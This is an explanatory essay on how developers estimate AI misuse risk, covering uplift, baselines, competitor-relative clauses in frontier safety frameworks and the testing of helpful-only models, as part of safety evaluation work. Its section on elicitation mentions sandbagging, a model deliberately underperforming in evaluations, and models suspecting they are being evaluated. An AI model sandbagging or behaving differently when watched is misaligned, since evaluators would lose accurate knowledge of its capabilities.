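# Misuse risk with no AI assistant, with an unsafeguarded assistant and with a safeguarded one

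## The three scenarios and the three differences between them

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for its users. Some of the help a capable assistant gives a chemist or a network engineer would also be useful to someone who wants to poison a city or shut down a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures that hinder such use, and must judge before a release whether the safeguards are enough.

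Suppose a developer has a new model that could help a novice cause mass harm. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and has put filters around it. To work out how much danger releasing it adds, an analyst has to compare a scenario in which the public has the safeguarded assistant with one in which the public has no assistant. Adding a third scenario, in which the public has the assistant without safeguards, shows how much of the danger the safeguards prevent.

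This three-way comparison and its notation come from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (May 2025). They worked at MIT, the AI safety research organisations Redwood Research and MATS, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about release. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers lacked both a metric for how well safeguards work and thresholds on that metric for a given level of risk.

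A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to AISI, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which also criticises the way AI researchers have borrowed it. In established practice a safety case follows a system from design to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. The criticism also applies to the three scenarios, since they all start from a model that already exists and so leave out the options of not training it or training it differently.

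### Misuse risk, attempts and safeguards

Misuse risk is the harm expected per year from people who deliberately use, or could use, an AI assistant to cause it. "Expected" has its meaning from probability theory, where each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. A yearly chance of one in a hundred that an attack does a billion dollars of damage amounts to ten million dollars a year, although in most years nothing happens. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm for each route of attack as a product:

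expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The words "or could use" let the definition apply even when there is no assistant. People who would have used it may still try with textbooks, search engines and other software, and some may occasionally succeed. Misuse risk without the assistant is therefore rarely zero.

Clymer and colleagues leave the unit of harm open and suggest annual deaths or financial damage. Either works if the analyst uses the same unit in all the scenarios. They also limit each estimate to a particular pathway, which the analyst finds by narrowing a broad category such as cyber offence to something like writing a computer virus. They don't specify how large "large-scale harm" has to be. For a sense of scale, Anterola and colleagues point to California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws under which a model poses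 a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

An attempt is a sustained effort by one actor to cause harm on that scale. In the 2025 model, an effort counts as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. A novice is an individual with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. This excludes governments, groups with trained specialists, and anyone who could cause the harm within two weeks. Clymer and colleagues assume that no novice succeeds in under two weeks, and they concede that their kind of safety case is hard to defend where a few requests to the assistant would be enough.

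A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure the developer takes to hinder misuse. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse, runs classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), checks users' identities, bans accounts and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays outsiders who report ways around these defences, and closes the gaps they find. Measures taken by society, such as hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack, are not safeguards in this sense. They can reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage if it does, whether or not the developer releases anything.

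### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes the same world over the same year, with a single thing changed.

In the no-assistant scenario, the developer does not deploy the assistant and everything else stays the same. The risk in this scenario is R(none). The baseline is the analyst's assumption about what tools and knowledge attackers would have anyway. The choice of baseline is open to dispute. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an actor with no access to any AI model, and reports that some companies have begun to compare their models with those of competitors instead.

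In the pre-mitigation scenario, the developer deploys the assistant with no safeguards, and it answers every request. The risk in this scenario is R(pre). In the post-mitigation scenario, the developer deploys the assistant with its safeguards, and the risk is R(post).

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that an assistant need not have first existed in an unguarded form, although the words "pre" and "post" suggest that order. A developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so that no earlier version without refusals exists. Evaluators then need the developer to make a "helpful-only" model as a stand-in. This model is distinct from the pre-mitigation scenario, which is a world in which the public can use it. A helpful-only model may be kept on a company's servers, where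 a few employees test it.

The figures in the following table are invented. An analyst would derive real figures from estimates of how many people make attempts, how long they persist, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

| Scenario | What the developer does | Risk | Expected harm, millions of dollars a year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-assistant | Does not deploy the assistant | R(none) | 30 |
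| Pre-mitigation | Deploys it without safeguards | R(pre) | 240 |
| Post-mitigation | Deploys it with safeguards | R(post) | 60 |

Before the developer decides, all three numbers are forecasts. Afterwards, only one scenario happens, and the other two become counterfactuals. If the developer releases the safeguarded assistant, nobody can observe R(none) or R(pre), and if it withholds the assistant, nobody can observe R(pre) or R(post). Any difference between two scenarios therefore includes at least one number that must be estimated because it can't be observed.

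The remaining scenario cannot be fully observed either, because its expected harm has to be inferred from the events of a year. When the harm comes from rare disasters, a year without one is about as consistent with an R(post) of 60 million dollars as with one of 6 million.

### The three differences

Subtracting the risks from one another in pairs gives three quantities, again in millions of dollars a year:

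- Unmitigated uplift = R(pre) − R(none) = 240 − 30 = 210
- Safeguard effect = R(pre) − R(post) = 240 − 60 = 180
- Residual uplift = R(post) − R(none) = 60 − 30 = 30

Unmitigated uplift is the risk that the assistant would add if it had no safeguards. The safeguard effect is the risk that the safeguards remove from a deployed assistant. Residual uplift is the risk that the assistant still adds with its safeguards working. The developer in the example wants to know the residual uplift, which is 30 million dollars of expected harm a year. The invented figures happen to make R(none) 30 million as well, so releasing the safeguarded assistant doubles the risk.

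The three quantities are tied together. Residual uplift equals unmitigated uplift minus the safeguard effect:

R(post) − R(none) = [R(pre) − R(none)] − [R(pre) − R(post)]

30 = 210 − 180

R(pre) appears on the right-hand side once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The identity holds for any three numbers, so it can't be used to check whether the estimates are good. It does show how little we can learn from the safeguard effect alone. If a more capable model had an R(pre) of 400 and its safeguards again removed 180, R(post) would be 220 and residual uplift would be 190. That is more than six times the earlier figure, even though the safeguards removed the same amount of risk.

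Errors in R(pre) can also cancel. If an analyst overestimates R(pre) by 50 but estimates R(post) independently, unmitigated uplift and the safeguard effect are both 50 too high, while residual uplift is unaffected. This does not apply to Clymer and colleagues' method, because they do not estimate R(post) independently. They first estimate how likely attempts are to succeed with the unsafeguarded assistant, then how much the safeguards slow attackers down, and use both to calculate R(post). A mistake about the unsafeguarded assistant can therefore carry over into the estimate for the safeguarded one.

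Under these definitions, residual uplift can be negative. An assistant that helped defenders more than it helped attackers could bring R(post) below R(none). Clymer and colleagues mention similar arguments, that a model could make society robust enough to be safe on balance even though some people misuse it, but leave them out of scope.

Published estimates for all three scenarios are rare. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the safety reports of leading developers and found that companies seldom tested a model both with and without its safeguards, and without both tests there is little to base a safeguard effect on. A survey about epidemics comes close to the full pattern. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, put their questions to 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records.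 They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

- 0.3% a year as the baseline
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza
- 0.4% if AI did so but strong countermeasures were in force

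Subtraction gives 0.95 percentage points for the rise, 0.85 for the effect of the countermeasures and 0.10 for what is left over.

These figures correspond only roughly to R(none), R(pre) and R(post). They are probabilities of one kind of event and do not account for its severity. The 0.3% is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever chance they gave to progress in AI and does not describe a world without the assistant. The countermeasures combine protections at AI companies with a legal requirement that firms making synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. An unknown part of the 0.85 points is therefore due to the screening, which is not one of the developer's safeguards.

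### What "uplift" refers to

Writers use "uplift" for more than one of these differences. The model in the 2025 paper outputs U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none), where A_post and A_none are the post-mitigation and no-assistant scenarios. This difference is residual uplift, which is 30 in the example. But the same paper begins by assuming that the assistant without safeguards "can provide meaningful uplift". There the word means the uplift from the unsafeguarded assistant, which is 210 in the example, so a reader who confuses the two will be off by a factor of seven.

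In their central formula, Anterola and colleagues use the term "AI-enabled additional harm" instead of "uplift", and define it as the harm with AI minus a baseline without AI. Their baseline has no AI at all, whereas Clymer and colleagues remove one assistant. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm with AI by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that let anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. Depending on the factor, the formula can express something close to either residual or unmitigated uplift.

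Other sources use "uplift" to mean an increase in what people can do, rather than in expected harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an "uplift study" as a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model to a group without it. Such a trial helps estimate one factor in the product above, the probability of success. Doubling novices' success rate doubles expected harm only if the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for changes in these other factors by splitting uplift into the rise in an attack's chance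 of success, the rise in the number of attacks, and the ability to reach larger and better-defended victims.

It also matters whether a risk threshold applies to a total or a difference. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues set out to show that risk stays below some level T. They say both that the safeguarded assistant "does not pose risk" above T and that it "does not increase risks" above T. Neither wording settles whether T limits all of R(post) or only the part that the assistant adds. If T is $50 million a year, R(post), at $60 million, is over the limit, but residual uplift, at $30 million, is well under it. Their model outputs a difference, which favours applying T only to the added risk, but whether a developer should decide on that basis is a further question.

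## The scenario without the assistant: which world to compare with

In the invented example, expected harm is 30 million dollars a year if the developer does not release its assistant. That figure depends on what attackers would use instead. It would be lower if they had only textbooks and a search engine, and much higher if a rival company had just published an equally capable model without safeguards. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the assistant can therefore report different uplifts if they make different assumptions about what attackers would use without it.

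Taken literally, the definition of the no-assistant scenario allows only one world for comparison, the one where attackers keep whatever rival models they already had. But researchers and companies often compare with some other world because they want to know more than what a single release changes.

### Four baselines

Some analysts compare with a world without modern AI, in which attackers have the internet, books and ordinary software. This comparison shows how much AI as a whole, including the new assistant, has raised risk. Experimenters use this baseline when they give a control group access to the internet but not to any AI model.

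Others freeze technology at a stated year, such as 2021 or 2023. This answers almost the same question, and because the date does not move, releases from different years can be compared on one scale. Attackers have a capable chatbot under a 2023 baseline but not under a 2021 one, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A stated year usually fixes only the attackers' tools. If hospitals have since improved their computer security, harm in the comparison world falls even though those tools stay the same.

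A current-world baseline includes everything available on the day of release, including competitors' assistants and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. This baseline fits the literal definition and shows what the release would change. It shifts whenever anyone releases a better model.

A developer can also compare a new model with its own previous one, to see whether the new model adds to what the public can already get from the company. In their policy brief on competitors, Williams and colleagues cite AISI's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. Companies use this comparison mainly to decide whether a model needs a fresh assessment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model fine-tuned from an earlier one ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the earlier one did not reach the "High" capability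 threshold. If the previous model was already dangerous, finding no added risk does not show that the new one is safe.

Suppose the 30 million dollars in the example describes the current world. Suppose also that expected harm would be 12 million a year with no modern AI and 16 million with the tools of 2023. With the safeguarded assistant on the market, harm is 60 million in every case, so residual uplift depends entirely on the comparison:

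| World compared with | Expected harm in that world | Residual uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 12 | 48 |
| Tools of 2023 | 16 | 44 |
| Everything available today | 30 | 30 |

Unmitigated uplift shifts by the same amounts, from 210 up to 228. The safeguard effect stays at 180 because it does not involve the no-assistant scenario. A developer can therefore report how much its safeguards reduce risk without settling the dispute over baselines, but it can't report how much risk its assistant adds until that dispute is settled.

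The table has no row for the previous-model comparison, which is usually between two models' test results. An analyst would have to estimate the harm done with the old model to turn this comparison into a figure like those in the table.

### What companies have written into their frameworks

Since 2023, several developers have voluntarily published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks use similar methods but differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds. A threshold that refers to "uplift" or "assistance" needs a baseline, but companies do not always give one.

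*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews these policies. "Marginal risk" is the risk that a new model adds relative to a baseline, so it has the same form as uplift. The paper sorts baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The review found that developers don't consistently specify which type they use.

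Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined whether companies measure their own risk against their competitors' models. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and the brief counts at least six that refer to competitor-relative risk, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. Microsoft includes "currently available open-weights models" in its comparison, while Amazon refers to "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

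Anthropic has changed its position most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it measured risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The company could relax its precautions if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available, but not on the grounds of what other companies' language models provided. The policy allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

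In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause. It applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic wrote that its own added risk would then be small and that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The clause was still in the May 2025 revision.

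Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Explaining the rewrite, the company describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That description fits the 2023 version better than the versions with the broader clause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

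The new policy uses more than one baseline. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, without specifying a year for comparison. When deciding whether to go ahead, Anthropic may also use a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment.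 If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report, not just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

OpenAI also uses both a fixed year and the current world as baselines. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)". But when OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. If a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall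 risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

Both companies thus compare with a fixed year in at least one test of whether a model is dangerous, and with the current world when they decide how much to do about it. A "High" rating in biology gives some information about a model's uplift over the tools of 2021, but to interpret a claim that its safeguards are sufficient, readers also need to know how far OpenAI took its rivals into account.

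OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. The company was still applying the framework two weeks later, in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns the security of model weights. The company may adjust its recommended security level if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It also notes that some mitigations have considerably less social value if the rest of the industry does not adopt them. The company removed a broader sentence from the February version, under which its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether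 others adopted similar ones.

Meta's framework of February 2025 sets the most demanding test. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta as defining its lower tiers, "high" and "moderate", by the level of uplift a model provides. For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks. If the critical test is taken literally, neither of two equally dangerous models meets it, because an attacker without one could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

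### The case for counting rivals' models

The argument for letting a competitor's behaviour affect one's own safeguards has several premises:

1. Someone whom the assistant refuses can get a rival model that is just as capable and has weaker safeguards.
2. That person knows about the rival model and can switch to it at little cost.
3. Having both models is no more useful to an attacker than having one.
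4. Attempts will therefore be about as frequent, successful and damaging whether the assistant refuses or not.
5. Safeguards cost money and time, and they sometimes block legitimate users.
6. A developer that keeps strict safeguards therefore pays these costs and prevents little harm.

Suppose a rival in the example publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards. Expected harm is then 220 million dollars a year even if the developer releases nothing, 240 million if it releases its own assistant without safeguards, and 222 million if it releases it with them. The safeguards now remove 18 million dollars of expected harm a year instead of 180 million, and residual uplift falls from 30 million to 2 million. The developer's decision matters far less, although society now faces 222 million dollars of expected harm a year instead of 60 million.

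All the attackers in the example now have a new tool, so this is a change in the world, whereas choosing a different row in the earlier table only changes a definition. A developer that kept using the 2023 baseline would report a residual uplift of 206 million dollars a year, but withholding its assistant would prevent almost none of it. Defenders of the current-world baseline consider that the wrong number for deciding whether to release.

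Anthropic also argues that if a cautious developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it gives much less support to weakening the filters on an assistant already on sale. Anthropic does not use it to justify weaker filters for known chemical and biological weapons, where it plans to maintain or improve its current protections whatever other companies do.

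### How the premises can fail

Williams and colleagues find the basic reasoning intuitive but doubt that its conditions hold. They rate it "questionable" that attackers know about the riskiest model. Information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public, and an attacker may simply use the best-known assistant, even if it is less capable. If the developer of that assistant relaxes its safeguards because a more obscure model has none, the attacker becomes more likely to succeed. Suppose that, in the example, many attackers would never switch to another model. Expected harm might then be 170 million dollars a year without the assistant and 180 million with the safeguarded version, while R(pre) stays at 240 million. The safeguards would then remove 60 million dollars of harm a year instead of 18 million. The case for relaxing them therefore depends on how many attackers would switch,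 which a developer can't determine by comparing the models' capabilities.

Switching also takes work. Williams and colleagues think it is probably easy in most cases, but they point to computing requirements and the difficulty of integration, especially for someone moving from a company's hosted assistant to an open-weight model. A person who downloads weights has to find hardware that can run them, and may have to connect the model to search and other software. The hosted assistant comes with all of this and may answer much faster. So even someone who already has weights of similar quality could get further in the same time if the hosted assistant stopped refusing. The size of this advantage depends on how good the tools around open models are and how soon open models catch up, both of which change over time.

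The third premise is the weakest of the three about attackers, in the brief's assessment. Two models can have different strengths, and an attacker may achieve more with both than with either alone. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how adversaries can misuse combinations of individually safe models. If models complement each other, a rival's unguarded model can make the developer's own safeguards more valuable, because those safeguards block help that the rival's model can't provide.

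A company would also have to show that the rival model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. Companies have trouble establishing the first point even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter protections without having determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a company may have little evidence except public documents, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, and observed behaviour, which does not reveal every safeguard. Commercial pressure makes a company more likely to overestimate a rival's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, and both mistakes lead the company to relax its own safeguards.

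### When every developer reasons this way

Even if a company makes no such errors, comparing its model with the current world can miss harm that several models cause together. Suppose two developers offer identical models without safeguards, and the two models together raise expected harm by 50 million dollars a year. If only one developer adds safeguards, attackers use the other model and the harm stays the same. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no expected harm while the other is available, even though working safeguards on both would prevent the full 50 million.

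Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure in the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would hold all five operators liable. The brief uses the case to warn companies about their legal position, especially those that recognise a risk and later weaken their protections because a competitor has weakened its own.

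Competitor-relative clauses can also affect what competitors do. If several companies have such clauses, one company that abandons its safeguards gives the others grounds to relax theirs, so the least careful company sets the standard. The literal definition of the no-assistant scenario is misleading here because it holds everything else fixed. One company's decision to relax its safeguards may lead others to do the same, and the comparison leaves out the harm that results.

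OpenAI's condition that it stay "more protective" than the other developer prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since neither may go below the other. It does not prevent a company from lowering its safeguards most of the way to those of a competitor that has almost none. The further condition on overall risk has to prevent that. The clause therefore depends heavily on the phrase "meaningfully increase", and Williams and colleagues point out that companies would have to decide what counts as meaningful.

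Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually with a different aim. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. That comparison keeps standards from slipping, whereas a competitor clause lets a company cite a less protected product as a reason to reduce its own protection. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They acknowledge a closer parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study may add little risk. Those laboratories, however, work under strict regulation.

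Defenders can accept much of this and still object to the alternative. A company can't remove its competitors' models by ignoring them, and strict safeguards inconvenience legitimate users even when they achieve nothing. Defenders can add that a failure shared by several companies calls for rules that apply to all of them, which one company can't create by acting as if it were still 2021. Anthropic takes roughly this position, and asks for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. It also promises to do more in some cases because of what competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, although it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

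If a company's rivals will behave the same whatever it does, and attackers can switch to a rival's assistant, the company's own safeguards prevent little harm. This argument holds for one company's immediate choice, but it does not show that the resulting level of risk is acceptable, and it fails if the company's choice influences its rivals. I think some influence is probably normal, because there are only a handful of leading developers and they all read one another's policies.

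### How small steps add up

The harm from a current-world baseline can build up even if no company relaxes any safeguard. Suppose five developers release new assistants one after another, and each assistant, with its safeguards working, adds 10 million dollars a year to the expected harm from the best tools already available. The figures below show risk above its pre-AI level:

| Release | Just before | Just after | Uplift over the current world | Uplift over the pre-AI world |
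|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Fourth | 30 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Fifth | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

All five developers correctly report an uplift of 10 million dollars a year, but after the last release, risk is 50 million dollars a year above the pre-AI level. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so no later report includes the risk it added.

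Now suppose that every developer has promised to add no more than 15. All five releases pass when compared with the current world, but the second already fails, at 20, when compared with the pre-AI world. Lowering the limit does not solve the problem, because a limit on each release constrains the total only if the number of releases is also limited. With a limit of 8, for example, a developer could split its improvement into two releases that add 5 each, and both would pass.

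A reader could recover the total by adding up the five reports, since each begins where the one before it ended, but only if every developer published a figure, used the same unit and method, and included everything released since the previous report. Companies do not report in this way. Williams and colleagues warn of gradual increases that nobody notices because each looks justified by itself. The workshop paper describes the same danger in models that each appear incrementally safe while their cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

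The example assumes that each release makes attackers more capable and that society's defences do not improve. If the assistants also helped defenders, the steps could be smaller or even negative. Comparing with a pre-AI baseline would also show that improvement, provided the analyst updated the defences in the comparison and attributed them correctly.

### Reporting both baselines

The workshop paper recommends that developers make clear whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Williams and colleagues conclude that companies should not treat competitor-relative assessment as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but they do not propose a replacement.

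A developer could go one step beyond naming its baseline and report its uplift against both. The two figures are connected:

uplift over the pre-AI world = uplift over the current world + risk that existing AI already adds

In the original example, where expected harm without modern AI is 12 million dollars, the equation gives 48 = 30 + 18. Most of the added risk comes from the new assistant, and its developer could prevent that part by withholding the assistant or protecting it better. After the rival publishes its unguarded model, the equation gives 210 = 2 + 208. The developer then has almost no influence over the total, and a government that saw only the 2 would have no reason to act. For the fifth release in the ratchet, the equation gives 50 = 10 + 40. Each developer is responsible for a modest share, so limiting any one of them would leave most of the risk in place.

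Anthropic's current policy requires part of this. Its risk reports must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and the company commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to what other developers' models already do. But absolute risk includes the harm that people would cause without any AI, so it doesn't show how much AI has added. It is also harder to estimate than a difference, as Williams and colleagues note, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating a total. A fixed pre-AI baseline keeps the advantage of measuring a difference, but the pre-AI world becomes more distant every year, and researchers will find it harder to observe how people work without tools that nearly everyone uses.

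## The assistant without safeguards: how its risk is estimated

In the invented example, expected harm would be 240 million dollars a year if the developer released its assistant without safeguards. Nobody wants to release it that way to measure the harm, so R(pre) has to be estimated from indirect evidence. An analyst takes a model that can stand in for the unsafeguarded assistant, measures how much it helps people with tasks that resemble parts of an attack, and then estimates how much harm that help would cause outside the test.

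### A stand-in that refuses nothing and has lost no skill

Bowen and colleagues require a pre-mitigation model to refuse no query and to have capabilities "similar or greater" than those of the released model in uncontroversial areas. The capability requirement excludes a crude early version that answers everything badly. It covers only uncontroversial areas because elsewhere the released model's refusals hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues state only the refusal requirement, defining the pre-mitigation assistant as "trained to be helpful-only and answer all requests".

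Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests at the same time as they train its other skills, so a copy saved before that training lacks much of the finished model's ability as well as its refusals. They may therefore have to build a helpful-only model, which is trained to help without refusing, specially for the evaluation.

A helpful-only model, built to stand in for the assistant without safeguards, can differ from the final version in more than its refusals. The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes the helpful-only models as having "harmlessness safeguards removed". On one long virology task, they scored lower than the final versions, so an evaluator who tested only the helpful-only models would have underestimated the assistant's ability on that task.

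In July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. This makes it less likely that testing a weak version will underestimate what the model can do without safeguards. Taking the best of several noisy scores also slightly overstates the model's ability, which is the safer error when the aim is to estimate an upper limit.

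### Models that only partly fit the definition

A developer can switch off classifiers because they are separate models, but the refusals an assistant learned in training remain in its weights. An assistant with its classifiers off and its refusal training intact falls between the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scenarios. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in tests on computer tasks without the additional safeguards used in production, the model still refused some malicious requests, though fewer than the other models tested.

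An assistant with looser safeguards can also be mistaken for one with none. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is broadly available and has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, and organisations can apply for access through verification programmes. Vetting customers is itself a safeguard, so both products belong to the post-mitigation scenario, with different users.

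Some tests that companies present as unguarded use models that still refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found that models in Meta's cybersecurity tests "without guardrails" kept refusing, and that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining how often they refused. If evaluators count refusals as failures, the score understates the model's capability. A model that could solve half the tasks but refuses one in five at random scores 40%. The effect can be larger on long tasks, since a model with a one-in-ten chance of refusing at each of ten steps has only a 35% chance of finishing without a refusal. Evaluators can report refusals separately from wrong answers, or use another model for the parts that were refused. Anthropic used another model for Claude Sonnet 4 on a second virology task, where a helpful-only version handled a portion that the main model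 had refused.

Even a model that refuses nothing may perform below its full ability in a test. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model through better instructions, more tools or more computing time. Bowen and colleagues regard pre-mitigation tests as only an approximation of the worst case, because someone may always find a better elicitation method. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says eliciting a model's full scientific usefulness is "error-prone" even for experienced researchers. Vaccaro and colleagues add the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. That isn't evidence of sandbagging, but Anthropic says it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

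More elicitation doesn't always give a better estimate of R(pre), because R(pre) depends on what attackers would get from the assistant, and most novices will get less than an expert evaluator does. But good elicitation methods spread, and an estimate for a whole year has to allow for that.

### When the safeguard is in the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents flagged as related to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than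 chance on knowledge related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further, on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards they had added after the main training.

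A developer cannot switch off a training-data filter once the model is trained. If the developer removes the refusals and classifiers, the model answers every question but still lacks knowledge that it would have had without the filter. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one with "no safety mitigations applied, meaning it does not refuse any user queries". The filtered model meets only the second half of this definition, because it refuses nothing but still has one mitigation in place. O'Brien and colleagues had also trained an unfiltered model for comparison, but a leading developer would have to pay for its largest training run twice to do the same.

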